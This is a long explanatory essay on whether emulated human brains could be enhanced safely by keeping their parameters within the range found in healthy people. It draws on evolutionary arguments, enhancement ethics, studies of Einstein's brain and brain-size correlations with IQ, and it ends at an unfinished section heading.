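# Enhancing emulated brains within and beyond the range of natural human variation

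## Emulated brains, their parameters and the range of healthy people

A brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce the thinking and behaviour of the person or animal it came from. To build one, researchers would record the brain's activity during life, preserve the brain after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image the slices, and trace every neuron and connection through them. They would then construct the model from the recordings and the tracing.

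Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which only has to give the right outputs, from an emulation, which gives them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It would imitate the writing well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent a plausible answer, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. The distinction matters for enhancement because strengthening a synapse in an emulation should have roughly the effect it would have in the brain, whereas the diary model has no synapses to strengthen.

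An emulated brain runs as software, so it can be edited, and some writers hope to edit emulations so that they think better than the original brains did. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* lists this as a risky route to much greater human intelligence. One proposal for making the edits safe is to keep the emulation's parameters within the range already found in healthy people.

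### Parameters and traits

An engineer would edit the model's parameters, which are numbers in the model. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a very simple model neuron, has only a handful of them. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) used it to model the whole brain of a fruit fly. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (Asis, 2026) reused that model and lists its parameters. Each neuron's voltage rests at −52 millivolts. Signals from other neurons push the voltage up or down, and between signals it leaks back towards rest with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, resets, and passes a signal to every neuron downstream. The signal's effect on each downstream neuron's voltage grows with the number of synapses (contact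 points) between the two cells.

One parameter of an emulated brain is the firing threshold. Lowering it to −47 millivolts makes a neuron fire on weaker input. A second parameter is the strength of a single synapse, which is 0.275 millivolts in the fly model and was the only one that Shiu and colleagues left free to adjust. Asis added a learning rate, which sets how much a synapse weakens when an odour comes with punishment.

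More realistic models have many more parameters. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, writes that a full mechanical simulation of a neuron would need, among other things, its electrical resistance and capacitance, the complete shape of its branches, and the concentration of each of dozens of kinds of ion channel, the protein pores that let current through the cell's membrane. The human neocortex has an estimated 164 trillion synapses, so a human emulation whose only parameters were one adjustable strength per synapse would have more than 10¹⁴ of them.

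A trait, unlike a parameter, is a measurable feature of the whole person, such as memory span (how many digits someone can repeat back) or a score on an intelligence test. Very many parameters together produce each trait. No single number in the model sets memory span, so nobody can increase it just by typing in a larger value.

The goal "make the emulation match an exceptional thinker" describes a trait, so the engineer still has to find out which parameters to change and by how much. The exceptional thinker's test score doesn't help with that. Two people might reach the same memory span with quite different synapses. A single parameter, such as the density of one kind of ion channel throughout the cortex, might affect memory, mood, sleep and the risk of seizures at once.

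Copying the parameters themselves would require measuring them in exceptional people, and in ordinary people for comparison. Almost no such data exist. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, human proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Even a complete wiring map would leave most of the parameters unknown. As Mineault points out, it would give the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the synapses' exact strength or delay, or the neurons' electrical properties.

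Benson-Tilsen sorts methods of raising intelligence into those that "copy nature's work" and those where we "figure it out ourselves". He puts emulation in the second group because someone would have to work out what makes the emulated brain smarter. Keeping emulated brains within the range of healthy people can be read as an attempt to move emulation into the first group. Whether this works depends largely on whether the range is one of traits, which psychologists have measured in great numbers of people, or of parameters, which almost nobody has measured in humans.

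### Where emulation stands in 2026

Nobody has emulated a human brain. The working models are partial models of very small animals. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and a 2024 model called BAAIWorm simulates 136 of them in detail and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl. For the fruit fly, which has about 140,000 brain neurons, researchers have complete wiring maps and models that cover nearly every cell. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues built a network of 172,433 neurons from a map of a fly's brain and nerve cord and ran it inside a simulated body (*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, 2026). Mineault stated that "we have not uploaded flies" in response to stunts with virtual flies that spread online in September 2026.

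Most of these models cannot learn, because their synapses never change strength. The recent exceptions are narrow. For example, Asis let 18,674 connections of a single type change and kept the rest of the brain fixed. The model has no sensors for pain, so Asis supplied the punishment by directly stimulating 12 dopamine neurons. A person whose synapses never changed could not form lasting memories, so a human emulation would need synapses that can change far more extensively than this.

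Models of the mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, cover only certain regions, such as a column of visual cortex with 230,000 neurons. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) reports estimates of three to eight years for full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish, and a few decades for the human brain.

All the evidence on whether staying in the human range is safe is indirect, because there is no human emulation whose parameters anyone could change. Researchers have, however, measured or changed neurons, genomes, bodies and simple simulated brains. These cases can show how ranges work in living things and in models of them, but how far the lessons apply to a human mind in software must be judged case by case.

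### The natural-range rule

Under the simplest form of the natural-range rule, a change to an emulation is safe if it stays within the range seen in healthy people, and unvalidated if it goes beyond that range. An unvalidated change may be harmless, so the rule would be refuted by a harmful change inside the range but not by a harmless one outside it.

Modellers already do something like this on a small scale. In one of the fly experiments, Asis let each learning synapse vary only between 0.1 and 1.8 times its original strength, with the upper limit set at about the strengthening that experimenters had measured. The meaning of such a limit is clear for one parameter at a time but not for two, as a picture of two familiar traits shows.

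Imagined data for 1,000 healthy men can be plotted on a graph with height along the bottom, weight up the side and one dot per man. In this example, the average man is 175 cm tall and weighs 75 kg, and the standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread around an average, is 7 cm for height and 10 kg for weight. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about two thirds of people lie within 1 SD of the average, about 1 in 740 lies more than 3 SD above it, and about 1 in a billion lies more than 6 SD above it. Heights among the 1,000 men would therefore run from roughly 154 to 196 cm and weights from roughly 45 to 105 kg. Each of these is a *single-parameter range*, which runs from the lowest to the highest value of one parameter or trait in healthy people, taken by itself. The two ranges form a rectangle on the graph.

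Tall men tend to be heavy, so the dots form a slanting oval and leave two corners of the rectangle empty. The *joint range* is the set of combinations found in individual healthy people, which here is the oval.

Now compare two men who are both 192.5 cm tall, one weighing 100 kg and the other 50 kg. Both are 2.5 SD from the average in height and 2.5 SD from it in weight, and both sit inside the rectangle. To see how unusual each combination is, one has to allow for the correlation between the traits, written ρ. With x and y as the distances from the two averages in SDs, the squared distance from the centre of the oval is

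d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²),

and, if both traits follow bell curves jointly, the share of people at least that far out is e^(−d²/2). Let ρ be 0.7. For the heavy man d² is about 7.4, and about 1 man in 40 is at least as far from the centre. For the light man d² is about 41.7, and the share is about 1 in a billion. His height is ordinary enough and so is his weight, taken separately. A man with both would be starving.

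*Interpolation* is predicting for a case that lies among those already observed, and *extrapolation* is predicting for a case outside them. People often draw the boundary between the two with the *convex hull*, the smallest region that contains all the dots and every straight line between them. On a flat graph, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the dots. The heavy man is inside the band and the light man is well outside it.

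For a solid oval, the hull and the joint range are nearly the same. They differ when the dots form a crescent, a ring or two separate clusters, because the rubber band then also encloses empty space. The average of any two healthy people lies inside the hull, even if no healthy person has ever had those values. "Inside the range" can therefore mean inside the rectangle, inside the hull, or inside the region where the dots are, and the result of applying the rule depends on which meaning is used. The choice is harder for an emulation because it has far more than two parameters, and unseen combinations become common even with surprisingly few measurements.

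### "Healthy", "normal" and "natural"

The rule also depends on the idea of a healthy person, which has already caused difficulty in discussions of genome editing. The US National Academies' *Enhancement*, a chapter of a 2017 report on editing human genes, warns that the words "normal" and "natural" can both bias judgement. "Normal" refers to a spectrum with no ideal state, since height, strength and eyesight all vary widely among people with nothing wrong with them. "Natural" suggests that something is wholesome, but many natural things are dangerous.

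Their example is the gene variant behind sickle-cell disease. A person with one copy has some resistance to malaria, while a person with two copies has red blood cells that can bend into a sickle shape, and falls ill. The variant persists in regions with malaria because the resistance offsets the disease. Since a natural variant can cause illness, the rule has to draw its range from healthy people rather than from everybody alive. The example also supports reading the rule in terms of combinations, because whether the variant does harm depends on the other copy of the gene. Its effect depends on surroundings too, since the advantage disappears where there is no malaria. An emulation would live in surroundings that no one in the healthy sample ever experienced, and 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* raises the possibility that human motives might not survive the move.

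Excluding unhealthy people also requires judgments that are not purely technical. The National Academies note that what counts as a disease partly reflects social agreement, and sometimes prejudice. For example, homosexuality was considered a disease in the 1950s, and many deaf people today reject the view that they need a cure. Whoever compiles the healthy sample has to decide such cases, and those decisions change the range.

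The same chapter draws a distinction close to the natural-range rule. Replacing a disease-causing variant with a common harmless one can be seen as therapy or prevention, while the chapter calls introducing a variant that is rare or absent in humans "a more radical step". This distinction is narrower than the rule because it concerns one variant at a time, which many people already carry without harm, whereas an engineer who wanted an exceptional emulation would change very many parameters together.

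### Three claims inside the word "safe"

Someone who calls a change to an emulated brain safe may mean any of three things. The first is that the brain still perceives, remembers and reasons coherently, at least as well as before. The second is that it stays healthy. An emulation has no heart or liver to fail, but it could presumably develop something like epilepsy, depression or psychosis, perhaps only after months of running. The third is that its character and values remain acceptable, both to the person emulated and to everyone who has to live alongside it.

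Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. An emulation might reason brilliantly for a year and then begin to have seizures. Another might be clever and stable but ruthless. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. A study of a single neuron can show whether a combination of parameters works, but not whether an emulation would be honest, and an IQ score is weak evidence of health or kindness.

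Staying within the human range is only a weak guarantee of good character. 80,000 Hours notes that emulations may well inherit human motives, and that humans can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel. Such people are within the range, and many are in excellent health, so a rule meant to protect character would have to base its range on people selected for character as well as health. Benson-Tilsen considers altered values a greater danger with emulation than with the other routes to higher intelligence, partly because much of what a person cares about depends on structures beneath the cortex. These vary more in their physiology than the cortex does, so modelling them accurately would take considerably more scientific work. Developers in a hurry could therefore produce an emulation that reasons well before they can produce one that cares about the right things.

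## The argument that a mind inside the human range is safe

No standard work on emulation seems to contain a full defence of the natural-range rule. The rule is pieced together from arguments about related subjects, such as artificial minds with human drives, the evolution of the brain, and the ethics of enhancing human abilities. These arguments support different versions of the rule, and the argument that a change is safe because it is small supports a rival rule.

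### Resemblance and mechanism

The closest argument is about an artificial mind built on the brain's principles rather than an emulation of a person. Its designers would work out the circuits behind human social drives, such as compassion and the wish for approval, and build the same drives into the machine. Most of these circuits are probably in the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep brain regions that control hunger, fear and other basic drives. The designers would then need a reason to believe the machine will behave well.

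A *resemblance argument* could support the claim that such a mind is safe. If the new mind is inside the human distribution in every respect, whatever we know about people also holds for it. Most people keep promises and comfort a crying child, so a new mind drawn from the same population probably would too, even if nobody understands why people do these things. If 1 person in 100 lacks empathy, the chance that the new mind lacks it is also about 1 in 100.

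The alternative is a *mechanism argument*. The designers would find out exactly how inborn drives combine with experience to produce moral intuitions, and use that to predict how a mind with particular drives and a particular upbringing will turn out. This is much harder, since neuroscientists have no such theory.

The resemblance argument depends heavily on the words "in every respect". Suppose a mind matches people in everything except that it has ten times as many neurons. No human has ever had that many, so nobody has observed how it affects kindness. If the designers reply that it makes no difference, they are making a claim about the causes of kindness, and they need the mechanism argument to defend it. The resemblance argument was supposed to make that work unnecessary, but a single difference is enough to require it.

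In practice, the machine would differ from a human in many ways. It would not grow up with a human body in a human community. Its designers would probably understand only part of the circuitry, perhaps the fifth of it that accounts for most social behaviour. Some differences would be deliberate, because few designers would want to copy spite or the lust for power. They might reduce or even eliminate the pleasure people take in a rival's misfortune, and raise compassion above the level of any living person. Some of these drives may be adjustable one at a time, but others may be so entangled that reducing a bad one also damages a good one.

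Greater intelligence would be another departure from the human range. Among people, there is no obvious link between intelligence and goodness. Emmy Noether, a brilliant mathematician, was by most accounts generous, but William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, spent his later years campaigning for eugenics. Even if psychologists found a firm relationship between intelligence and kindness, applying it to a mind far more intelligent than anyone in their data would be extrapolation.

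Taken literally, though, "in every respect" is too strict. Almost every newborn has a genome that nobody has had before. The first people to live on a space station were outside all earlier human experience in at least one respect, and nobody expected that to make them cruel. The phrase has to mean every respect that matters, and deciding which ones matter takes at least rough knowledge of mechanism. So the resemblance argument probably weakens gradually as the departures become more numerous and more important. Rough knowledge was enough to judge the effects of weightlessness, but there is almost none about the effects of having ten times as many neurons.

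An emulation would start in a better position than the artificial mind. The person it came from grew up in a body and among other people, so it would have human drives and decades of human experience, and nobody would have to rebuild the circuits from theory. If the scan and the model were accurate, its unedited parameters would be those of one healthy person. It would differ from that person mostly in its circumstances. It would have a simulated body or none, it might think faster than the people it talks to, and it might have copies.

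Surroundings can strongly affect how a mind develops. Children who spent their first years in Romanian orphanages with very little care often had lasting difficulties, although presumably most were born with ordinary brains. Adults are less malleable than infants, but an emulation that can learn will keep changing in response to its environment. The natural-range rule limits only the parameters, so it can provide only part of what the resemblance argument requires.

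The rule also allows more adjustment in some parts of the brain than in others. Researchers disagree about how much the circuits for social drives vary between people. Some think these circuits are essentially the same in everyone, and that people differ in jealousy mainly because their cortex has learned different things. Others think the circuits themselves differ widely in strength and organisation. If the first view is right, the healthy range of the circuits' parameters is narrow. An engineer who kept to the rule could hardly adjust a drive at all, and healthy people would provide no evidence about the effects of adjusting one.

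### Parts that evolved together

One reason to expect trouble outside the human range is that the parts of the brain evolved together, so each works well when the others behave in their usual way. If an engineer enlarged the frontal cortex, its signals would have more influence relative to signals from elsewhere, and the regions that receive them did not evolve to handle that balance. Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which much of the brain is smaller than usual but the frontal lobes are largely spared, may be a natural example of such an imbalance.

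Human brains have been tested over thousands of generations and billions of lives, but this has made them robust only to conditions that occurred during that time and, with luck, to some others. They cope well with the constant loss of single neurons, but less well with certain small chemical changes. Drugs, tumours and lack of sleep can all trigger psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality. Two of the main hypotheses attribute psychosis to abnormal levels of chemicals that carry signals between neurons: too much dopamine in one part of the brain, or too little glutamate in another.

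Several changes together may be worse than the sum of their separate effects. If the brain has some slack to absorb changes, the first change uses up part of it, and there may be none left for the fifth or sixth. An engineer who wants to raise one parameter might have to adjust five others that depend on it, and then twenty more that depend on those five.

This argument favours the joint range over the single-parameter range. If the parts of a brain suit each other, the evidence covers combinations of values that have occurred together in one person. An engineer who took a high value of one parameter from one healthy person and a low value of a different parameter from another could produce a combination that has never been exposed to natural selection.

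Sexual reproduction shuffles gene variants in every generation, so each child has a new combination, and most children are healthy. A variant that worked only with a few particular others would soon be separated from them, so selection tends to favour variants that work in many combinations. Brains are therefore likely to tolerate many new mixtures of common variants. However, a child's brain can adjust to its mixture throughout development. Editing the emulation of a fifty-year-old changes the parameters after most of that adjustment has finished.

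### Why evolution has not done it already

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned this kind of suspicion into a procedure. They suggest that before making a change meant to improve people, one should ask, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. If there is no good answer, the change may well have a hidden drawback, and one should proceed only with great caution. They describe three kinds of good answer.

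The trade-offs of a larger or more active brain may have changed since our ancestors' time. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, or about 60% in newborns. When food was scarce, a larger or more active brain could be a serious burden, and the width of the birth canal limited the size of a baby's head. Many people now have plenty to eat and can have caesarean births, so a treatment that modestly increased brain growth might be an improvement even though evolution never produced it.

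These constraints barely apply to an emulation, which needs electricity and computer hardware but does not have to find food or fit through a birth canal. That is a fairly good reason to think that some enlargements of the cortex would be useful even though they never evolved, but it is not evidence that the rest of the brain would work well with the enlarged part. It is also easy to apply this reasoning too widely, for example to sleep. An emulation could do without sleep if sleep only saved energy, but Bostrom and Sandberg point out that it has other, poorly understood functions, so cutting it may do more harm than burning extra calories would.

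Another possible answer is that natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, whereas people also want to be happy, to understand mathematics and to live in a decent society. This answer works only if one can name a plausible way in which the change would have reduced reproduction, and is willing to accept that effect. If someone proposes to double mathematical ability and can think of no way in which it would have put our ancestors at a disadvantage, the change may have a harmful effect that nobody has noticed, such as a serious illness.

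Finally, evolution may have been unable to make the change. Cells cannot build a titanium skeleton, for example. Selection can get stuck when every small step toward an improvement makes things worse. People might be better off without an appendix, but a smaller one is more likely to become inflamed, so selection may be unable to gradually eliminate it. Selection is also slow. A recessive variant that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it.

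*The Wisdom of Nature* comes nearest to the natural-range rule when it discusses how slowly selection works. If a gene variant has a desirable effect, arose recently and is still spreading, then giving it to people who lack it, or imitating its effect, would probably meet the challenge. The paper's example is the ability to digest milk as an adult. Many healthy people have this ability, and others lack it because it has not had enough time to spread to them.

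But the challenge and the rule are different tests, and an enhancement can meet one without meeting the other. An engineer has published a theoretical design for artificial red blood cells that would perform far outside the natural range. The design meets the challenge because evolution could not have made such cells, though their compatibility with the body would be a separate question. Raising an average person's mathematical ability to that of a great mathematician stays within the human range, but the challenge still requires an explanation of why such ability is rare. The existence of great mathematicians doesn't provide that explanation, though there may be a harmless one.

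### Health, character and reproduction

Natural selection favours health only as far as it helps people leave descendants, so it is a weak guarantee of health. The ε4 variant of the apolipoprotein E gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease from middle age onwards, but it also reduces diarrhoea in childhood and may protect a child's mental development. Selection can preserve a variant that helps children survive and harms them decades later. It can also preserve a variant that protects some people and harms others, as with the sickle-cell variant.

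An emulation whose parameters are all within the human range might still run for longer than anyone has ever lived. Selection has never acted on a mind with two hundred years of memories, and no healthy person has had one.

Natural selection does even less to ensure good character. Bostrom and Sandberg consider a hypothetical drug that makes people more compassionate. Greater compassion could have put an ancestor at a serious disadvantage. He might have spared an enemy who came back the next day, failed to make credible threats, or given away more than others would return. His group might have benefited while he left fewer children. The usual human level of compassion may therefore be lower than would be best for everyone else. If so, raising it, even past the human range, could improve character.

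They also mention a suggestion that sociopathy persisted among our ancestors because it is an advantage when rare. A few people who exploit others' trust can do well, but as their numbers grow, there is less trust left to exploit. On this account, selection kept a small share of sociopaths in the population indefinitely, all of them well inside the human range.

Copying would remove whatever keeps the share of dangerous people small. If a company made 10,000 copies of one charming and ruthless employee, each copy would be within the range of human individuals, but the group would be unlike any human community. The same holds for milder flaws and for flaws that an engineer introduces by mistake. Giving each copy somewhat different edits would help, because the copies would be less likely to all share the same error.

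Observing living people supports the rule better than natural selection does. If somebody is clever, healthy and kind, then at least one brain with her parameters works, whatever selection was favouring. This is strong evidence about her combination of parameters, in surroundings like hers, over the years people have known her. It is weaker evidence about combinations that only resemble hers. The argument about parts that evolved together is a reason to worry about those combinations, but an engineer cannot use it to work out how different from hers a combination must be before problems start.

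### Distance from the starting person

A rival criterion is how far the edited mind is from the original, regardless of how it compares with other people's minds. The argument for it is that if a person starts with good values, and values depend fairly smoothly on brain structure, then a slightly altered version of that person will still have good values.

One can write the smoothness assumption as an inequality. Let p be the full list of an emulation's parameters and V(p) some measure of its values. Values are smooth, in a strong sense, if there is a constant L such that

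|V(p′) − V(p)| ≤ L × |p′ − p|

for every edited list p′. The change in values is then at most L times the size of the edit. If L is small, a modest edit is fairly safe, whether or not anyone has ever had the resulting parameters.

The argument's appeal is easiest to see in everyday cases. You are still yourself after a course in linear algebra, and you probably still would be after a gene therapy that changed one variant to help you learn a little faster. A new mind built from scratch to be equally clever might have almost any values, so most people would much rather be replaced by their slightly cleverer selves than by that mind.

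Judging an edit by whether the result falls within the human range can lead to the opposite conclusion from judging it by the size of the change. On an intelligence test with an average of 100 and an SD of 15, one edit might raise an emulation from 85 to 145, or from 1 SD below average to 3 SD above. Another might raise an emulation from 175 to 182.5, or from 5 SD above average to 5.5 SD above.

| | From −1 to +3 SD | From +5 to +5.5 SD |
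|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | 4 SD | 0.5 SD |
| Share of people above the end point | about 1 in 740 | about 1 in 53 million |
| Judged by the range of the trait | inside | probably outside |
| Judged by distance | a large change | a small change |

The word "probably" is there because the top of the range depends on how many people have been measured. A sample of 1,000 should include one or two people above +3 SD. A sample of a million would most likely include nobody above +5 SD, so the second emulation would be outside the range before the edit. If the bell curve held exactly for all eight billion people alive, about 150 of them would be above +5.5 SD, and the edit would be inside the range. Intelligence tests are unreliable at that level, so nobody could find these people by testing. Measuring more people can therefore change an edit's classification from unvalidated to safe without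 any change to the edit.

The human range gives useful but incomplete reassurance about the large edit. People at +3 SD exist and most of them are well, so a mind can work at that level. But they have had their ability since childhood, and their memories, habits and friendships formed along with it. The edited emulation would have the memories and habits of someone at −1 SD and the reasoning of someone at +3 SD. Perhaps no healthy person has ever had that combination, even though each part of it is within the human range. The emulation might also find its old friends and interests dull, which we could not predict by looking at people who were born clever.

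Distance gives better reassurance about the small edit, at least about character, but the 0.5 SD measures a difference in traits, while the inequality concerns parameters. Nobody knows whether gaining half an SD at that level would take a small change to a few parameters or a large change to billions.

Nobody knows L either, and it may be very large in places. When a neuron is just below its firing threshold, a tiny change can determine whether it fires. Whole networks also have tipping points. A slightly more excitable cortex might work normally for months and then have a seizure. Near a tipping point, the small size of an edit is therefore little assurance that it is safe.

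### Small chemical differences

A 2026 objection to emulation gives some idea of how large L might be. It distinguishes the brain's moment-to-moment signalling from the slower rules by which synapses change over hours and days. The signalling seems fairly robust, because people who have lost a good deal of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. The learning rules appear more delicate. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, and lack of sleep both impair the formation of memories. A change to one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that helps break down dopamine, measurably affects cognitive style.

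According to the objection, an emulation whose learning rules were slightly wrong would probably be coherent at first and then drift away from the original person, much as someone might change after years on a drug. It could also enter states that no biological brain can reach. Making a person substantially cleverer is a far larger intervention than changing one enzyme, so it would probably have larger side effects.

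A defender of the natural-range rule can reply that people with these differences are mostly fine. Large numbers of healthy people carry each of the two common forms of COMT. Millions take antidepressants and remain recognisably themselves, often happier. If healthy people already have the differences that worry the objectors, those differences are evidence that the healthy range contains a good deal of harmless variety.

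This is a reasonable reply about sanity and general health, but accepting it means accepting that a small physical difference can noticeably change a personality. Keeping the difference small therefore isn't enough on its own to preserve character, and a person can be healthy and still not be the person family and colleagues knew.

The reply also covers only differences that real people have. An error in a model of learning need not resemble the effect of any drug or gene variant. Living brains partly adapt to a drug over weeks, but an emulation would do so only if its makers had modelled the processes responsible. Benzodiazepines are also a poor example of harmless variety, because they damage memory, and someone editing an emulation to think better would want to avoid that.

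### Moderate enhancement as an ethical limit

The philosopher Nicholas Agar proposes a limit similar to the natural-range rule, but for other reasons. According to *Weak transhumanism* (Brennan, 2023), he accepts moderate enhancement, which raises important abilities to levels within or just beyond what is currently possible for humans, but rejects radical enhancement, which raises them far beyond that.

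Agar argues that a radically enhanced woman might find her earlier life so boring and irrelevant that her former self would in effect be dead. He also argues that enhanced beings might claim a higher moral status than ordinary people and treat them roughly as people now treat animals. Science could advance beyond what unenhanced scientists can understand, and superhuman sport might bore ordinary spectators. These reasons have little to do with seizures or psychosis, because in each case the enhancement works and the enhanced are coherent and healthy. Much of the harm falls on unenhanced people.

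So Agar's argument cannot show that changes within the human range are safe, and it would hold even if radical changes never caused illness. It overlaps with the safety question only where it concerns identity. Some evidence about identity comes from deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease and other disorders. Brennan notes that some patients get relief from their symptoms but also acquire new dispositions, feel unlike themselves, and wonder whether a trait belongs to them or to the device. This happens even though the treatment moves their symptoms towards the healthy range.

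Brennan suggests that people who want enhancement might cope better with such changes, because they would expect them and could prepare with psychological support. That seems plausible, but he acknowledges that the evidence to test it does not yet exist. Someone may also welcome a change in advance and regret it afterwards. A more awkward possibility is that the change leaves them unable to regret it.

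His main proposal is to reach radical enhancement through many moderate steps. Once a society has lived with one modest improvement for a while, the improved level becomes normal, and the next improvement starts from there. The natural-range rule would allow a similar gradual increase if successful emulations could join the sample of healthy minds. An emulation edited by half an SD would extend the range by that amount, and eight rounds would move the limit by 4 SD. Under the smoothness inequality, eight equal steps in the same direction allow eight times as much change in values as one. Comparing each version only with the previous one could miss a steady drift.

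Brennan guards against part of this by measuring every enhancement against the individual's own baseline at age two or later, and by requiring the total effect on any one person to remain moderate. Larger gains then have to come from changes made before birth or in early childhood, so that each generation grows up with them. An emulation of an adult is already past that stage, so under Brennan's conditions an engineer could improve it only moderately in total, whether in one step or several small ones.

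## What is known about the brains of exceptional thinkers

An engineer who wanted to make an emulation much cleverer while keeping it within the human range would need to know how the brain parameters of exceptional thinkers differ from other people's. Researchers have looked for such differences in the preserved brains of a few famous people. They have also compared brain measurements with test scores in large groups, but these include few exceptional thinkers.

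### Einstein's brain

When Albert Einstein died in 1955, aged 76, the pathologist Thomas Harvey removed his brain, photographed it and cut it into about 240 blocks. Harvey kept most of them for decades and gave pieces to researchers who asked.

Marian Diamond and three colleagues, including Harvey, published the first comparison in 1985. They counted neurons and glia (cells that support neurons and help regulate synapses) in four areas of Einstein's cortex and in the same areas of 11 other men. In one area, part of the left parietal lobe, Einstein had significantly more glia per neuron. Neuroscience For Kids' *What Became of Albert Einstein's Brain?* lists several problems with the study. The other men had died at 64 on average, and the ratio may change with age. Diamond's team did not report the men's intelligence or causes of death. The team also cut at least four thin sections from each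 block but examined only one.

Hines (2014), in *Neuromythology of Einstein's Brain*, reviewed the whole literature and concluded that it doesn't support any link between the structure of this brain and Einstein's abilities. The pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic (2014), in *The Myth of Einstein's Brain?*, quotes his main statistical point. Diamond's team examined seven measures in four areas, which makes 28 comparisons. A test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm 1 time in 20, so 28 tests should give 1.4 of them on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be

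1 − 0.95²⁸ ≈ 76%.

The 28 results are not fully independent, because several of the measures use the same cell counts. Still, one significant result out of 28 is about what an ordinary brain would produce.

In *The exceptional brain of Albert Einstein*, Witelson, Kigar and Harvey (1999) compared the shape of Einstein's whole brain with the brains of 35 men whose average IQ was 116, and compared its pattern of folds with those of 56 women as well. They counted a measurement as different if it was at least 2 SD from the men's average. The width of each half of Einstein's brain only just qualified, at 7.5 cm against an average of 6.5 cm (SD 0.5 cm). They also reported that a fold called the parietal operculum was missing on both sides, which they had not seen in any of the other 91 brains. Mathematical thought and spatial imagery depend heavily on that part of the cortex, so they suggested that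 the unusual anatomy might be related to Einstein's gifts.

Their table contains 45 comparisons, counting left and right separately. If the measurements follow bell curves, an ordinary man should be at least 2 SD from the average on about two of them. Einstein was that far from the average on six, but five of those reflect the width of his brain, so they are nearly a single finding.

Falk, Lepore and Noe (2013), in *The cerebral cortex of Albert Einstein*, examined 14 rediscovered photographs of Einstein's brain, most of them taken from unusual angles, and compared the folds with published descriptions of 85 brains. They concluded that the operculum, the fold that Witelson's team had reported missing, was present. Enlarged cortex had hidden the groove behind it in the usual side view. They also concluded that the brain was not spherical or unusually symmetrical, although Witelson's team had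 thought it was. They did find other unusual features, such as four ridges instead of three in the right frontal lobe and enlarged areas for the face and tongue. They still consider it reasonable to think that unusual parietal lobes helped Einstein with mathematics.

Falk and colleagues connect the enlarged face and tongue areas in Einstein's brain with his remark that the elements of his thought were partly "muscular". Hines objects that such explanations come after the fact, and argues that nobody who read the remark beforehand would have predicted a large tongue area. He proposes giving researchers unlabelled slides and asking them to pick out Einstein's.

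One of the oddities of Einstein's brain, an enlarged knob of cortex controlling the left hand, is probably related to his having played the violin since childhood. Some other violinists have the same enlargement, and Falk and colleagues think that both inheritance and practice produced Einstein's. Copying it might improve an emulation's fingering on the violin but would not make the emulation better at physics.

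According to Scientific American, half a dozen reports have each suggested a different feature of Einstein's brain as the source of his genius. Even if all of these features were real, we could not tell from a single brain which of them contributed to relativity, which resulted from playing the violin, and which had no effect.

### Brain size in large groups

Studies of many people can separate a real association from one person's peculiarities. Brain size is the obvious first measure, although the brains of famous people give little reason to expect a strong link with ability. Einstein's brain weighed 1,230 grams, somewhat less than the average man's 1,400, and Falk and colleagues estimate that it weighed about 1,350 grams in his youth. The novelist Ivan Turgenev's brain weighed 2,012 grams, and that of Anatole France, a Nobel laureate in literature, weighed 1,017.

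Brain volume has a real but small correlation with IQ. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people who had a brain scan and an intelligence test, and found a correlation of 0.24. The team also recalculated it many times, varying which studies they included and how they weighted them. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters of the reasonable choices gave no more than 0.26. The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* describes a single sample of 18,426 middle-aged and older people in which the correlation was 0.276.

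The square of a correlation r gives the share of variance that one measure explains in the other. For r = 0.24 this is about 6%, and it turns out to be the share of the gap between an average and an exceptional person that copying would close. Someone z SD above average in intelligence is, on average, only r × z above average in brain volume. If larger volume caused the whole correlation, giving that volume to an average emulation would raise its intelligence by

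r × (r × z) = r²z.

A thinker whose IQ is 3 SD, or 45 points, above average typically has a brain 0.72 SD larger than average. Enlarging an average emulated brain to that size would raise its IQ by 0.17 SD, or 2.6 points, leaving it more than 42 points below the thinker's.

The engineer could try to make up the rest by enlarging the brain further. At 0.24 SD of intelligence per SD of volume, a gain of 3 SD would require enlarging the brain by 12.5 SD. Witelson and colleagues found a standard deviation of 118 grams in brain weight, so the enlarged brain would weigh almost 2.9 kg, more than twice the normal weight. The association would be useless as a guide long before that point, because it comes from people with ordinary brains.

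These calculations are generous because they assume that size causes intelligence. Part of the correlation may come from another factor that affects both, such as childhood nutrition. Men have considerably larger brains than women but about the same average intelligence. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, other features of structure and connectivity probably compensate for the difference in size, which suggests that a brain's size has to suit the rest of it. To enlarge an emulated brain, an engineer would have to add neurons and synapses and choose the properties of every one, because volume isn't a parameter of an emulation.

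### Living neurons from surgical patients

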